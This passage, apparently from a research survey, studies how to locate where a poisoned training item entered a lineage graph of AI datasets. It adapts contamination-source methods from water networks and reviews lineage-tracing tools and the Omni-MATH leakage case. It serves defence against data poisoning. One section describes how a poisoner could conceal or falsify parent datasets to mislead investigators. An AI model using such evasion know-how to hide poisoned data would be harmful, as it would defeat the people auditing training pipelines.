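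Choosing a value for μ would also be hard, because one team may use a parent dataset the week it comes out and another may use it four years later. A curator also takes rows from all the parents in a single build, so the item doesn't arrive sooner by one route than by another. E has the same release date whether the item came through C or D. The estimator would still produce scores from such dates, but the scores would reflect the builders' schedules.

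Collecting more poisoned items would not fix this, because even a thousand poisoned rows in E share one release date and so give only one observation of the delay. Pinto and colleagues prove that random delays average out over many items, and that accuracy quickly approaches the best that fixed delays would allow, but they assume that the source sends out each item independently.

Dates do give an order, because nobody can build a dataset from a parent that doesn't exist yet. Li and colleagues therefore remove any arrow in their lineage graph whose parent is dated later than its child. They date each dataset by its timestamp on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, or by its paper's publication date, whichever is earlier. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a similar tracing system that uses only the Hugging Face timestamp, so the two systems could give the same dataset different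 dates.

Even the order can be wrong if it relies on release dates. A laboratory might build D from an internal copy of A, then publish D in March and A in June. The check would then delete the arrow A→D, although it is correct. Without that arrow, A can no longer explain the detection in F, so the investigator would drop A from the candidate set even if it was the entry point.

Some localisation methods use only the order in which observers were affected. One of these, Spearman centrality, which Zhan and colleagues describe, favours candidates whose nearer observers were affected earlier. It still assumes that effects take longer to reach more distant observers, which may not hold for datasets. For example, dataset A may have a direct child built last month and a great-grandchild built three years ago.

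Dates other than release dates can be more useful. If the poisoned web page first appeared in May, a scrape completed in February cannot have contained it. Suppose A and B were both complete by February, and the curators of D merged them in July. If there was a single entry point, it must have been D, so the page's date distinguishes between candidates that the release dates could not. For datasets that consist of web addresses, the relevant date is when each user downloaded the contents.

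Successive releases of one dataset can also provide an approximate arrival time. If the January release of D is clean and the April release contains the item, the item entered D between the two builds. The investigator can then check which parents or processing steps changed in that period. This only works if the old releases still exist.

### The parent named in each row

Pinto and colleagues' observers also record the neighbour from which the item arrived. This has a much closer counterpart in datasets, some of which have a field in each row naming the dataset or website the row came from. Unlike a release date, this field can depend on the route that the particular item took.

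In the seven-dataset example, suppose the poisoned row in E has a field that correctly names C. The item must then have entered at C or passed through it. Entry at C cannot explain the detection in F, so A is the only single entry point left. No pair of release dates could have narrowed the source to A.

If the field names D instead, all three candidates remain. This doesn't prove that C was clean, because C may also have held the item and lost its copy in deduplication. The field in F is even less useful if it records only the immediate parent, since F's only parent is D. But some curators may keep the inherited field instead of overwriting it, so the row in F could still name A or B, two steps back, even if D is no longer available. An investigator therefore has to know whether a field names the latest parent or the original source.

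These fields are often missing, and someone who plants a poisoned row could also fill in a false source. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, tried to recover the missing information for datasets used in reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check, many of which have no clear source annotation. They fingerprinted every prompt and went through the datasets in date order, recording each place where the same fingerprint appeared and any source information that came with it. For prompts without an exact match, they searched for others with a similar meaning and checked the proposed matches by hand. If too many prompts remained untraced, they looked for further datasets that might be the source and repeated the process.

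They attributed more than 99.7 per cent of about 1.45 million rows to 20 original sources, such as particular websites and competitions. That figure counts every row that received an answer, so the share attributed correctly may be lower. The rows were also ordinary training problems, and nobody had planted them or tried to hide their origin. Still, the result suggests that row-level tracing can work well when investigators can read all the relevant datasets.

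Date order identifies the earliest dataset in the collection that holds a row, but later datasets may have taken the row from somewhere else. If datasets E and F both inherited a row from D, and D is missing from the collection, the earlier of E and F will look like the other's source.

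## How is a source found from a few yes-or-no readings?

When dates don't help, an investigator still has the arrows of the lineage graph and a few test results. Water engineers have similar evidence when a sensor detects a contaminant and nobody knows where it entered the pipes. *Contamination source inference in water distribution networks* (Ortega, Lage-Castellanos and Braunstein, 2017) treats the search as a *mixed-integer linear programme* (MILP), an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method can work with only one or two sensors that report either "contaminated" or "clean".

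### Water that flows one way

Ortega and colleagues model the water system as a directed graph with no cycles, so water never passes the same point twice. Each pipe is an arrow with a fixed delay, the time water takes to travel along it. They calculate the delays beforehand with EPANET, a standard program for simulating water networks. Time advances in whole steps, and at each step a node is either contaminated or clean.

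A node is contaminated if the contaminant is entering the system there at that moment, or if any node directly upstream was contaminated one pipe delay earlier:

sᵢ(t) = vᵢ(t) OR sⱼ(t − Δⱼᵢ) for at least one upstream neighbour j

Here sᵢ(t) is 1 if node i is contaminated at time t, vᵢ(t) is 1 if node i is an origin at that time, and Δⱼᵢ is the delay from j to i. Nothing in this rule is random, so the origins determine every later state.

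The next step is to build a *time-expanded graph*, which has a separate copy of every node for every time step. If water takes three steps to flow from X to Y, the copy of X for step 4 has an arrow to the copy of Y for step 7. An origin is now a node at a particular time, so a leak that lasts five steps counts as five origins.

Each reading narrows down the possible origins. A clean reading rules out every node and time from which contaminated water would have reached the sensor at that moment, which usually makes the problem much smaller. A detection adds a *covering constraint*, which requires at least one origin among the nodes and times that could have caused it, including the sensor's own location. The programme then finds the smallest set of origins that satisfies all the constraints.

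In one of the paper's examples, a sensor detects contamination at steps 5 and 9 only. Water from node 0 can reach the sensor by two paths, one taking two steps and the other six, so a single release at node 0 at step 3 explains both detections. Node 2 is closer to the sensor but would have needed two releases. The programme therefore returns node 0, though the researchers point out that this would be wrong if there had been two releases at node 2.

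### Why the smallest set?

The preference for few origins comes from Bayes' rule. Because the flow is deterministic, the probability of the readings given a proposed set of origins is 1 if the set reproduces them exactly and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule therefore ranks the sets that reproduce the readings by their prior probabilities alone.

Suppose each of n possible origins is real with probability q, independently of the others. A particular set of k origins then has prior probability qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and each additional origin multiplies this by q/(1 − q). If q is 1 per cent, each additional origin makes an explanation 99 times less probable. Because contamination is rare, the most probable explanation is the one with the fewest origins.

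The same optimisation appears in *group testing*, which dates from the screening of American conscripts for syphilis during the Second World War. Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson (2013) explain in *Group testing algorithms* that a laboratory can mix blood from several soldiers and test the mixture once. If the test is reliable, a negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive result means that at least one of them is infected. Testing a dataset is similar, because the result also depends on all the datasets it descends from. In the seven-dataset example, a test of E is in effect a pooled test of A, B, C, D and E. However, the lineage graph fixes these pools in advance, whereas a laboratory can choose which samples to mix.

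Finding the smallest set can be slow. *On the optimality of some group testing algorithms* (2017) relates it to set cover, an NP-hard problem, and describes a faster approximation that lets the variables take fractional values. In practice, a large network may not be a serious obstacle. *Numerically Efficient Water Quality Modeling and Security Applications* reports that a related mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which uses positive and negative water samples, found the source quickly on a network of more than 12,000 nodes with over 100 time steps.

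### The seven datasets as constraints

For datasets, the simplest version leaves out time. Let x_A be 1 if the poisoned item entered at A and 0 if it did not, and likewise for the other six. The three original readings then give these constraints:

| Reading | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Item found in E | x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + x_E ≥ 1 |
| Item found in F | x_A + x_B + x_D + x_F ≥ 1 |
| Item not found in G | x_B = 0 and x_G = 0 |

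The programme minimises the sum of all seven variables. Setting either x_A or x_D to 1 and the other variables to 0 satisfies every constraint, so A and D are equally good answers. Checking the candidates by hand, assuming perfect copying and testing, gives the same result. The programme is more useful in larger graphs, or when no single entry point can explain all the readings.

This method suits datasets better than the rumour models do because it takes account of the direction of the arrows, treats a dataset as either containing the item or not, and works with very few readings. Untested datasets add no constraints, which is right, since Zhan and colleagues warn against treating an unobserved node as an unaffected one. They also note that the choice of which nodes to observe can be informative. For example, if curators tend to withdraw datasets they suspect of contamination, a dataset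 that is no longer available is more likely than average to have held the item.

The assumption that entry points are independent is harder to defend. Suppose tests find the item in C, E, F and G. No single dataset can explain both C and G, but three pairs explain all four results: A and B, A and G, or B and C. The programme treats these pairs as equally good. But A and B are both web scrapes, which can easily overlap, so that pair is more plausible. *Model-Based and Graph-Based Priors for Group Testing* (Lau, Scarlett and Sun, 2022) shows how to include such knowledge. It uses a prior that makes linked items more likely to be defective together, and converts the resulting problem into an integer linear programme. A link between A and B would break the tie in favour of that pair.

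### Tests on water networks

Ortega and colleagues tested their programme on simulated contamination from a single node. They began with random networks of 20 to 200 nodes and averaged each plotted result across 1,000 events. With two sensors, the true origin was among the programme's optimal answers in almost every case. In a 200-node network, adding the second sensor also cut the number of possible sources from about ten to between one and two on average.

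They then tested the pipe network of Modena in Italy, modelled with 268 nodes. The success rate stayed above 75 per cent for contamination lasting 1 to 75 time steps (up to about 37 minutes), but it tended to fall as the contamination lasted longer. This makes sense because the programme counts each additional step as another origin, so it is biased towards explanations with shorter contamination.

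Cities often keep their pipe maps secret, so the researchers also generated artificial networks of 50 to 500 nodes that resembled Modena's. With one sensor, the optimal answers included the true origin about 99 per cent of the time, but there were usually many optimal answers. In most cases only one path joined the source to the sensor, and every node on that path explained the detection equally well. A method that lists the whole path will nearly always include the source. The same would happen in a lineage graph if each dataset had only one parent.

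The programme did much worse with more realistic physics. Real contaminants spread out in the water and may become too dilute for a sensor to detect. The programme treats the resulting clean reading as proof that every corresponding point upstream was clean too, so it often eliminated the true source when Ortega and colleagues simulated realistic diffusion with EPANET. They don't give a failure rate, but they call this rigidity the method's main drawback.

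### How clean readings mislead

A clean reading can mislead in two ways. A filter or deduplication step may have removed the item before it reached the tested dataset, so the test is correct but the dataset's parents may still contain it. The test may also miss an item that is present. For instance, an investigator who searches a random 1 per cent of the rows in a huge dataset will miss a single poisoned row 99 times out of 100.

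The programme handles both badly:

| Readings | Datasets ruled out | Smallest explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Item in E and F; G clean | B, G | A alone, or D alone |
| Item in E and F; G and C clean | A, B, C, G | D alone |
| Item in E and F; G clean; D wrongly clean | A, B, D, G | C and F, or E and F |

In the second row, suppose the item entered at A and the builders of C filtered it out. The programme assumes that children inherit everything, so the clean reading at C rules out A and wrongly breaks the tie between A and D in favour of D. The investigator has no reason to suspect a problem, since entry at D would explain every reading.

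In the third row, nobody has tested C, and the test of D misses the item. This rules out every dataset that could have passed the item to both E and F, so the programme has to assume two separate entries. Neither is at the true entry point, whether that was A, B or D. Both of the programme's answers include F, which now meets Aldridge and colleagues' definition of a "definite defective", the only remaining explanation for a positive test. The missed detection in D has therefore produced an apparently certain finding against the curators of F.

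Sometimes the contradiction is visible. If the investigator had tested A directly and found the item there, that detection would require x_A = 1, while the clean reading at C would require x_A = 0. The programme would have no solution, so the investigator would know that at least one assumption was false.

### Putting a price on errors

The programme can allow a clean reading to be wrong, with a penalty for each error. Lau and colleagues describe a version that adds one variable per reading, equal to 1 if the reading is an error, and minimises the number of origins plus η times the number of errors. The weight η depends on how rare origins are and how often tests fail.

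Suppose each dataset has a 1 per cent chance of being an entry point, tests miss the item 5 per cent of the time, and someone has confirmed each detection by reading the poisoned text. Each extra entry point then makes an explanation 99 times less probable, and each missed detection makes it 20 times less so. On a logarithmic scale, a missed detection counts as ln 20 / ln 99, or about 0.65, of an entry point. Lau and colleagues give the equivalent formula for tests with equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

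This corrects the third row of the table. Two separate entries have a total penalty of 2, while a single entry at A or D with one missed detection has a penalty of 1.65, so the programme returns A and D as alternatives. The second row would not change, because D has a penalty of 1 and A has 1.65. Preferring D there is reasonable if A and D were equally plausible beforehand. A now remains possible, though, at odds of 20 to 1 against it relative to D, and an investigator who asks for the next-best answers will see it.

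Confirming the detections is important because, if the tests also gave false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the most probable explanation in the third row would be that none of the datasets had ever held the item.

Water utilities already have software that can find a likely source even when some readings don't fit. *Water Security Toolkit User Manual* (Klise, Siirola and colleagues, 2014) describes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that penalises disagreement with the readings. It is solved repeatedly, excluding earlier answers each time, to produce a list of alternatives. The toolkit also has a simpler Bayesian method for a single source, which by default multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.95 for each reading it explains and by 0.05 for each one it doesn't. In the manual's worked example, both methods rank the true source equal first with two other nodes, even with five sensors.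 The Bayesian method gives each of the three a probability of one third. It takes less than a second of computing time, while the MILP takes more than six minutes.

More samples can break such ties. In *Optimal determination of grab sample locations and source inversion*, Wong, Young and colleagues choose the next sampling locations to distinguish as many pairs of candidates as possible. If A and D are the remaining candidates, testing C is useful but testing D is not, because D would contain the item whichever of them is the source.

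A fixed penalty per reading still misrepresents items that disappear during copying. If the builders of C filtered the item out and ten other datasets descend only from C, all eleven will test clean. The programme then counts eleven separate missed detections against A, each making A look 20 times less likely, although a single filter explains them all. Testing more of C's descendants would make the investigator more confident in the wrong answer.

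More elaborate error models can have the same problem. *Group Testing* (2019) describes "Z channel noise", in which a test that should be positive comes out negative with a fixed probability, and "dilution noise", in which each defective item separately may fail to show up. Z channel noise resembles a poor test, while dilution noise is closer to losing an item on its way downstream. Both models assume that errors in different tests are independent, but a filter affects all the datasets downstream of it at once.

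### Does belief propagation fix the problem?

Ortega and colleagues had named probabilistic methods as the best way to improve their programme, and they developed one a year later. Ortega, Lage-Castellanos and Braunstein (2018), in *Contamination Source Detection in Water Distribution Networks using Belief Propagation*, calculate a probability for each node instead of searching for the smallest set of origins. For histories that obey the flow rule, the probability is proportional to

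exp(−λ × origin nodes − γ × entry times − η × contradicted readings)

where "entry times" counts every time step at which contaminant enters at an origin node. A high λ favours few source nodes, a high γ favours short leaks, and a high η means more trust in the sensors. Histories that break the flow rule receive a very large additional penalty.

Calculating the probability that a particular node is the source requires adding up the probabilities of every history in which it is, and there are far too many. *Belief propagation* approximates this sum. It breaks the model into small pieces, each linking a node to its immediate upstream neighbours, and estimates from each piece how likely its nodes are to be contaminated. Neighbouring pieces use these estimates to update their own, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing. *Bayesian inference of epidemics on networks via Belief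 Propagation* (2013) reports that the results of a similar method are exact on trees. They are approximate on graphs with loops, and even the seven-dataset graph has a loop, because A reaches E through both C and D.

The researchers tested the method on Anytown, a small benchmark network in which 16 nodes could have contaminated the sensor. They used EPANET to simulate diffusion and decay, so the contaminant that took the longest paths never registered at the sensor. With λ and γ set to 6 and η to 2, the method found the true source with a probability of almost 1. It did this by overriding some of the clean readings, which the earlier programme could not do.

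However, the result depended on the settings. Raising η to 8 produced two origins instead of one, and with λ and γ at 4 the calculation did not converge. An investigator who doesn't already know the source has no obvious way to tell which settings to trust. If η is too low, the method may also discount the detections and return a result of no contamination.

In a realistic simulation on the Modena network, the contamination began at node 19, but the method gave a high probability to node 10. Both nodes lie on a single chain of pipes, and the researchers explain that the sensor readings cannot distinguish between the nodes along it. A correct calculation would have divided the probability among those nodes, so the figure for node 10 was misleadingly high. The researchers advise treating a high probability for one node in a chain as applying to the whole chain.

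The method therefore partly solves the problem of false clean readings, though the evidence comes from one realistic simulation on each of two networks. It still assumes that contamination always flows downstream. If the builders of C removed the item, the model can keep A as a candidate only by treating the correct clean reading at C as a sensor error, and it will still predict that C's descendants contain the item.

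*The zero-patient problem with noisy observations* (Altarelli, Braunstein and colleagues, 2014), an epidemiology paper, also uses belief propagation, but it gives each link its own probability of transmission and each observation its own table of error rates. In a lineage graph, one failed transmission from A to C could then explain the clean readings in C and all ten of its descendants. For an unobserved node, the table makes every reading equally likely, so the node adds no evidence. The model can also estimate the transmission probability from the observations, but Altarelli and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated epidemics in which every link had the same probability. Datasets may need a different probability for almost every arrow.

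### Releases as time steps

The time-expanded graph also has a counterpart for datasets, in which each release has its own node and releases replace time steps. If the builders recorded which release of each parent dataset they used, nobody needs to estimate a delay.

Suppose D's January release used the first releases of A and B, and its April release used the same release of A but a new one of B. F's two releases were each built from the corresponding release of D. If the first release of F is clean and the second contains the item, the clean reading rules out the first releases of D, A and B, so the item must have entered in the new release of B, D or F. A single test of F could not have ruled out A. The conclusion depends on the item surviving each step, so it would be wrong if F's curators had filtered the item out of the first release only.

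Counting releases separately can also make the smallest explanation misleading. Suppose both releases of D contain the item and used the same release of B, but each used a fresh scrape of A. If a poisoned web page was online throughout, it could have entered both scrapes. The programme counts this as two origins and returns B instead, because a single entry there would also explain both detections. This is the same mistake as overlooking a water node that leaked twice. Ortega and colleagues' later model could reduce it by applying one penalty, λ, once to each dataset and another, γ, to each release in which the item enters. With γ set low, the total penalty for two entries at A would be only slightly higher than for one at B, and A would remain a serious candidate until somebody tested it.

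## How much is known about which datasets were built from which?

All of these methods assume the lineage graph is known, and the yes-or-no method uses little other information. But nobody has a complete lineage graph for real datasets. Curators describe their sources in papers, blog posts and dataset README pages on Hugging Face, with no standard format, so anyone who wants a graph has to piece it together from this documentation. In 2026, two research groups described systems that use language models to read it.

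### From documentation to arrows

Li and colleagues started with 83 popular text datasets for the later stages of training. Their system works backwards from each one, using language-model *agents* that can fetch documents as well as read them. A sourcing agent searches the dataset's README for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Extracting agents then fetch the linked material and remove the irrelevant parts.

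Next, tracing agents list the datasets that the curators used as sources. This takes some judgement, because a paper may also mention datasets used only for testing or comparison. For each parent, the agents record how the curators used it, the supporting evidence, and their own confidence. A curator might copy rows unchanged or have a stronger model write new answers to old questions. If the documentation says only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agent infers the method from context or records it as direct copying. Some arrows marked as copying may therefore represent heavy rewriting, which a poisoned item would be less likely to survive.

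Finally, an aggregation agent merges duplicate records and matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers. It discards low-confidence arrows that have no verifiable evidence and arrows whose parent is newer than the child. People review other doubtful cases. The system repeats this process for each newly found parent until it reaches datasets that have no known parents or date from before 2020.

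The result is a graph of 430 datasets and 971 arrows. Some datasets count towards more than one domain:

| Domain | Datasets | Average depth | Average number of parents | No recorded parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 99 | 2.92 | 3.30 | 38% |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 3.78 | 44% |
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 2.51 | 68% |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 3.98 | 48% |

Maths curators tend to refine one another's work over several generations, while general datasets more often combine material from many sources at once. The three most reused datasets, hendrycks_math (19 direct children), gsm8k (14) and NuminaMath-CoT (13), are all maths datasets. The most reused general dataset, FLAN, has seven.

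Some datasets have far more parents than average. The web corpus FineWeb has 111, and the next three largest aggregators have 79, 70 and 54. Detecting a poisoned item in one of these datasets does little by itself to narrow the search for where it entered.

Of the 430 datasets, 212 have no recorded parent. Some of these are starting points, such as collections scraped from a website. Others may have parents that their curators never mentioned. The graph doesn't distinguish between the two, so an investigator who traces an item back to one of these datasets can't tell whether it came from an earlier one.

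The graph also leaves out many children, because the system only searches upstream. In the seven-dataset example, a search that started from E and F would find A, B, C and D but not G, whose clean reading was the evidence against B. An investigator would have to look for such side branches separately. For the same reason, the 19 children of hendrycks_math in the graph are only those on a path to the starting datasets.

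All releases of a dataset share one node, because the system identifies datasets by their Hugging Face names, which don't change between releases.

### How accurate are the arrows?

Li and colleagues don't report what share of their arrows are correct, or what share of the true arrows they found. They manually review low-confidence extractions, so they could easily miss an error that an agent made with high confidence. They acknowledge that language models sometimes invent things, and that the system cannot recover a source that curators failed to report or deliberately concealed.

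An earlier version of the graph gives a rough idea of how stable the results are. In December 2025, the same laboratory's *OpenDataArena* used a similar system to trace 70 starting datasets, and found 411 datasets and 941 arrows. The same three maths datasets were prominent, with 16, 13 and 13 uses. But the average depths were much greater than in April, at 5.18 rather than 2.92 for maths datasets and 4.83 rather than 1.05 for general ones.

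Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from how they define a domain. The December maths graph contains 378 datasets, nearly all of the 411 in the global graph, so it seems to include everything upstream of the maths starting points, whatever the subject. The April paper counts only 99 datasets as maths. The December paper also attributes 435 source datasets to one collection, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. That is more than its global graph contains, possibly because it counted some datasets once for every route that leads to them. These discrepancies make the average depths an unreliable basis for deciding how many hops of error an investigator could tolerate, though they don't mean that the arrows are wrong.

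Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, describe a newer system, ModSleuth, which traces models as well as datasets. They applied it to four model releases with unusually good public documentation and recovered 1,060 dependencies, each with supporting evidence. Some chains were eight steps long, and the developers hadn't known about several of the dependencies. The researchers say no complete graph exists to compare theirs with, and they treat their result as a lower bound because ModSleuth can find only what official sources disclose.

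Including models in the graph matters because curators often use them to write, rewrite or filter data. For example, Adhikesaven and colleagues traced FineMath, a dataset used to train the language model SmolLM3, through a filtering classifier to Meta's Llama models. A graph of datasets alone has no node for such a classifier or for a model that writes training answers, so if the unwanted behaviour came from one of these models, no algorithm could locate its source on that graph.

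Names are another source of error. "Olmo 3 32B" could refer to more than one version of a model, and datasets often appear under internal names or as unnamed parts of a mixture. ModSleuth attaches each dependency to the most specific name that the evidence supports, even if that is only a family of models. Guessing the wrong version would add a false arrow and leave out the true one.

### Test questions that spread downstream

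Li and colleagues found Omni-MATH test problems in Caco-1.3M and other datasets. This is the closest real example of following an unwanted item through dataset lineage. A model accidentally trained on these problems may score well by remembering the answers, so the test no longer measures its ability.

The researchers first used the graph to find routes by which the problems could have spread. They then searched the downstream datasets for exact copies. The percentages are shares of the 4,406 test problems, not of each training dataset:

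| Dataset | Test problems found | Recorded routes from Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | 4,265 (96.80%) | Direct; through DeepScaleR-Preview |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 3,502 (79.48%) | Direct |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | 2,554 (57.97%) | Direct |
| Caco-1.3M | 1,672 (37.95%) | Through DeepScaleR-Preview; through Big-Math-RL-Verified |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 1,275 (28.94%) | Through Big-Math-RL-Verified |
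| SYNTHETIC-2-SFT-verified | 1,014 (23.01%) | Through Skywork-OR1-RL-Data |
| Fast-Math-R1-SFT | 214 (4.86%) | Through Light-R1-SFTData |
| Light-R1-SFTData | 122 (2.77%) | Direct; through DeepScaleR-Preview and then LIMO |

The graph established only that the problems could have reached these datasets, and matching the text showed that they were there. Another test set, TheoremQA, has a recorded route of five arrows to a dataset called ScaleDiff-Math, but Li and colleagues list no leaked questions for that dataset. The items may have dropped out along the way, or survived in a form that exact matching misses.

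However, matching alone would not have shown how the problems reached Caco-1.3M. Even with the graph, the route an individual problem took can be uncertain. The numbers of test problems in DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified add up to 6,056, but the test set has only 4,406 problems, so at least 1,650 must be in both datasets. If one of these also appears in Caco-1.3M, it could have come from either parent.

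The counts can also show where the graph may be wrong. Fast-Math-R1-SFT contains 214 of the test problems, but every recorded route to it passes through Light-R1-SFTData, which contains only 122. That leaves at least 92 unexplained. An arrow might be missing, or the builders might have used a different release of Light-R1-SFTData. The unexplained problems might also be in Light-R1-SFTData with slightly different formatting, which would hide them from an exact search.

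This was easier than a poisoning investigation would be. Li and colleagues already knew what the items were and where they came from, so they could search forwards from Omni-MATH rather than infer the source from a few contaminated datasets. Omni-MATH was also a documented source for some of the datasets built from it, and *OpenDataArena* had already found its link to Big-Math-RL-Verified in December.

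### Missing records and signed ones

Most of the evidence about everyday record-keeping concerns models rather than datasets. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9 per cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Undocumented base models were an obstacle for 40.0 per cent of publishers and 45.3 per cent of users. Many also complained that the information was scattered across different sites.

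Publishers mostly blamed incomplete documentation on a lack of time. Secrecy was a less common reason, though some said competitive concerns or proprietary data often limited what they documented. Only about 7 per cent of the publishers and 5 per cent of the users whom Ajibode and colleagues invited took part. Those who did may well care more about documentation than most, in which case tracing is even rarer than the survey suggests.

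Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 models that a security database had flagged for problems such as unsafe files and built-in backdoors. Only 22.2 per cent had a declared parent. Some of the others may have had no parent, the same ambiguity as with the 212 datasets in Li and colleagues' graph. None of the recurring patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found in code using the flagged models included a check on where the model came from. These models were not flagged for poisoned training data, but a developer who never checks a model's origin is unlikely to know which datasets it was trained on.

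*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mapped 908,449 models using the relationships that publishers had declared. The map doesn't cover undeclared inheritance through training data, or distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. These links matter most for tracing poisoned data, and Han and colleagues call identifying them an open research question.

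Researchers can try to fill in missing records, but a graph made for one purpose may not suit another. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares model lineages before and after adding missing information. It keeps only one parent for each model, partly to stop the number of paths from growing too large. This may be reasonable for counting common patterns of reuse, but in the seven-dataset example it would remove either A or B as a parent of D, and the removed parent could be the true entry point.

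A more ambitious solution is to record lineage when a dataset or model is built. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) proposes *lineage attestations*, digitally signed statements of what a dataset or model was built from. Software could check them automatically, and a company could confirm certain facts about its sources without publishing all of them. The software industry already signs build records using frameworks such as in-toto and SLSA. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, these frameworks assume that each product has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result. But AI developers often combine many sources, and two identical training runs can produce different models.

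Companies also have reasons not to take part. A data licence may forbid disclosure, the training method may be a trade secret, and admitting to a source may expose the company to lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that regulation or contracts will eventually have to require some disclosure.

Signatures would make it harder to alter a record later, but they don't guarantee that the record was accurate to begin with. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an attacker who has taken over a training system could issue a valid record for a poisoned run. A curator could likewise sign a list of parent datasets that leaves one out.

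### What a wrong graph does to the answer

To see how errors in the graph affect localisation, suppose that the item entered at A, and that tests found it in E and F but not in G. If copying and testing are perfect, the correct graph leaves A and D as candidates. Changing a single arrow has very different effects, depending on where the arrow is:

| Error in the graph | Smallest explanations | Is A still included? |
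|---|---|---|
| None | A alone, or D alone | Yes |
| D→F is missing | F together with A, C, D or E | Only as one of a pair |
| B→G is missing | A, B or D alone | Yes |
| False arrow C→F | A, C or D alone | Yes |
| False arrow A→G | D alone | No |

An arrow into a contaminated dataset shows a route by which the poison could have arrived. If D→F is missing, F seems to have no parents, so every explanation has to include poison entering separately at F. The investigator would blame F's curators with apparent certainty, even though all the tests were correct. A false arrow into F is less serious, because it only adds C to the list of suspects.

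If G is clean, the effects are reversed. Without the arrow B→G, G's clean reading no longer helps rule out B, so the investigator has one more candidate to check. The false arrow A→G does more damage, because G's clean reading then seems to prove that A was clean. An agent could create such an arrow by mistakenly treating a dataset as one of G's sources when G's curators used it only for comparison.

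If copying is imperfect, a false arrow is less decisive but can still be badly misleading. Under the earlier assumptions of equal starting odds and a 90 per cent chance that each child keeps the item, the correct graph gave A a probability of about 47 per cent and D about 48 per cent. Adding the false arrow A→G lowers A to about 8 per cent and raises D to about 84 per cent.

Sometimes the entry dataset is missing from the graph, and then no method that chooses among the graph's nodes can find it. If A is missing and the item has been detected only in E and F, D looks like the obvious source. If tests then find the item in C and D as well, it will seem to have entered twice, as it does when only the arrow from A to D is missing.

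The Omni-MATH case shows how this could happen with real datasets. If the test set were not in the graph, an investigator looking for affected datasets without an affected parent would find three on the recorded routes: DeepScaleR-Preview, Big-Math-RL-Verified and Light-R1-SFTData. Light-R1-SFTData would qualify because its recorded parent, LIMO, has no reported leak. Skywork-OR1-RL-Data also took problems directly from Omni-MATH, but the investigator would miss this because it has an affected parent, DeepScaleR-Preview.

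The three datasets would be sensible places to start cleaning, but they are not the common source. To find that source, the investigator would have to suspect that the same problems were unlikely to have entered all three separately, and look for a parent dataset missing from the graph.

### Gaps that someone wants

Random gaps in the lineage graph would be manageable. If 10 per cent of arrows were missing at random, a chain of three arrows would still be complete about 73 per cent of the time. An investigator could estimate the rate of missing arrows from well-documented datasets and reduce their confidence in the conclusions accordingly.

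But someone who deliberately publishes a poisoned dataset has a reason to hide the arrow from the source of the poison. They could copy a trusted dataset, add rows from another source, and describe the result as a cleaned-up version of the original. The declared parent would be genuine, and only the source of the poisoned rows would be missing. If the trusted dataset were too large to search, investigators couldn't rule it out as the source. A poisoner could also name a parent they never used, which would create a false arrow and cast suspicion on another dataset.

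The rate of missing arrows in ordinary datasets is therefore a poor guide to the rate in an attack. Even if curators documented 99 per cent of their sources, the missing 1 per cent could include the only route back to the entry point. A method that assumed a 1 per cent chance of a gap would then put far too high a probability on its answer.

A poisoner who plants text on a website or buys an expired domain doesn't write the documentation of the datasets that later include that content, so the lineage recorded from the scrape onwards may be accurate. A curator who isn't a poisoner also has a reason to leave out a source if it was unlicensed, and unlicensed data may have been checked less than an official release. The rows themselves can still reveal an undeclared parent if enough of them survive in a recognisable form.

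## What do copying, deduplication and rewriting do to the spread model?

An arrow in the lineage graph shows that an item could have passed from parent to child. Whether it did depends on how the builders processed the parent's rows, so the spread model has to describe that processing. The earlier calculations assumed that each child keeps the item with probability 0.9, independently of the others. This is a *retention probability*, the chance that an item in a parent survives into a given child. In real datasets, the retention probability is rarely the same for every arrow, and some building steps are deterministic.

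### Copying in bulk

Li and colleagues sort the arrows in their graph into five types. In the simplest, the builders include all or part of a parent dataset unchanged. In the others, they reword old questions, have a model write new answers to old questions, generate new questions from old ones, or combine material from several parents.

If builders copy a whole parent dataset, the retention probability is 1 for every row. If they copy part of it, they usually choose by subject, language or quality, so the probability for each row is either 0 or 1. They therefore keep or drop a thousand poisoned rows on one subject together, and two teams looking for the same kind of row will make the same choice. The rumour models instead treat each link as a separate random event.

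Which pages the builders of a dataset copy can greatly change the estimate of the source. In the seven-dataset example, the clean reading at G left B with only a 4 per cent probability of being the source. Suppose, however, that the poisoned page is in English and the builders of G took only the French pages from B. G would then be clean wherever the item had entered, so its reading is no evidence against B. B's probability rises to about 31 per cent, compared with 35 for D and 34 for A. Now suppose instead that the builders of G took exactly the same pages from B as the builders of D did. Any item that reached D from B would also have reached G, which is clean, so B cannot be the source. The graph and the readings are the same in both cases, and a calculation that uses an average retention probability is wrong in both.

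### Random samples

Chance does play a part when builders take a random sample of a parent. If the parent holds k copies of an item, and each copy has an independent probability p of getting into the sample, the probability that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

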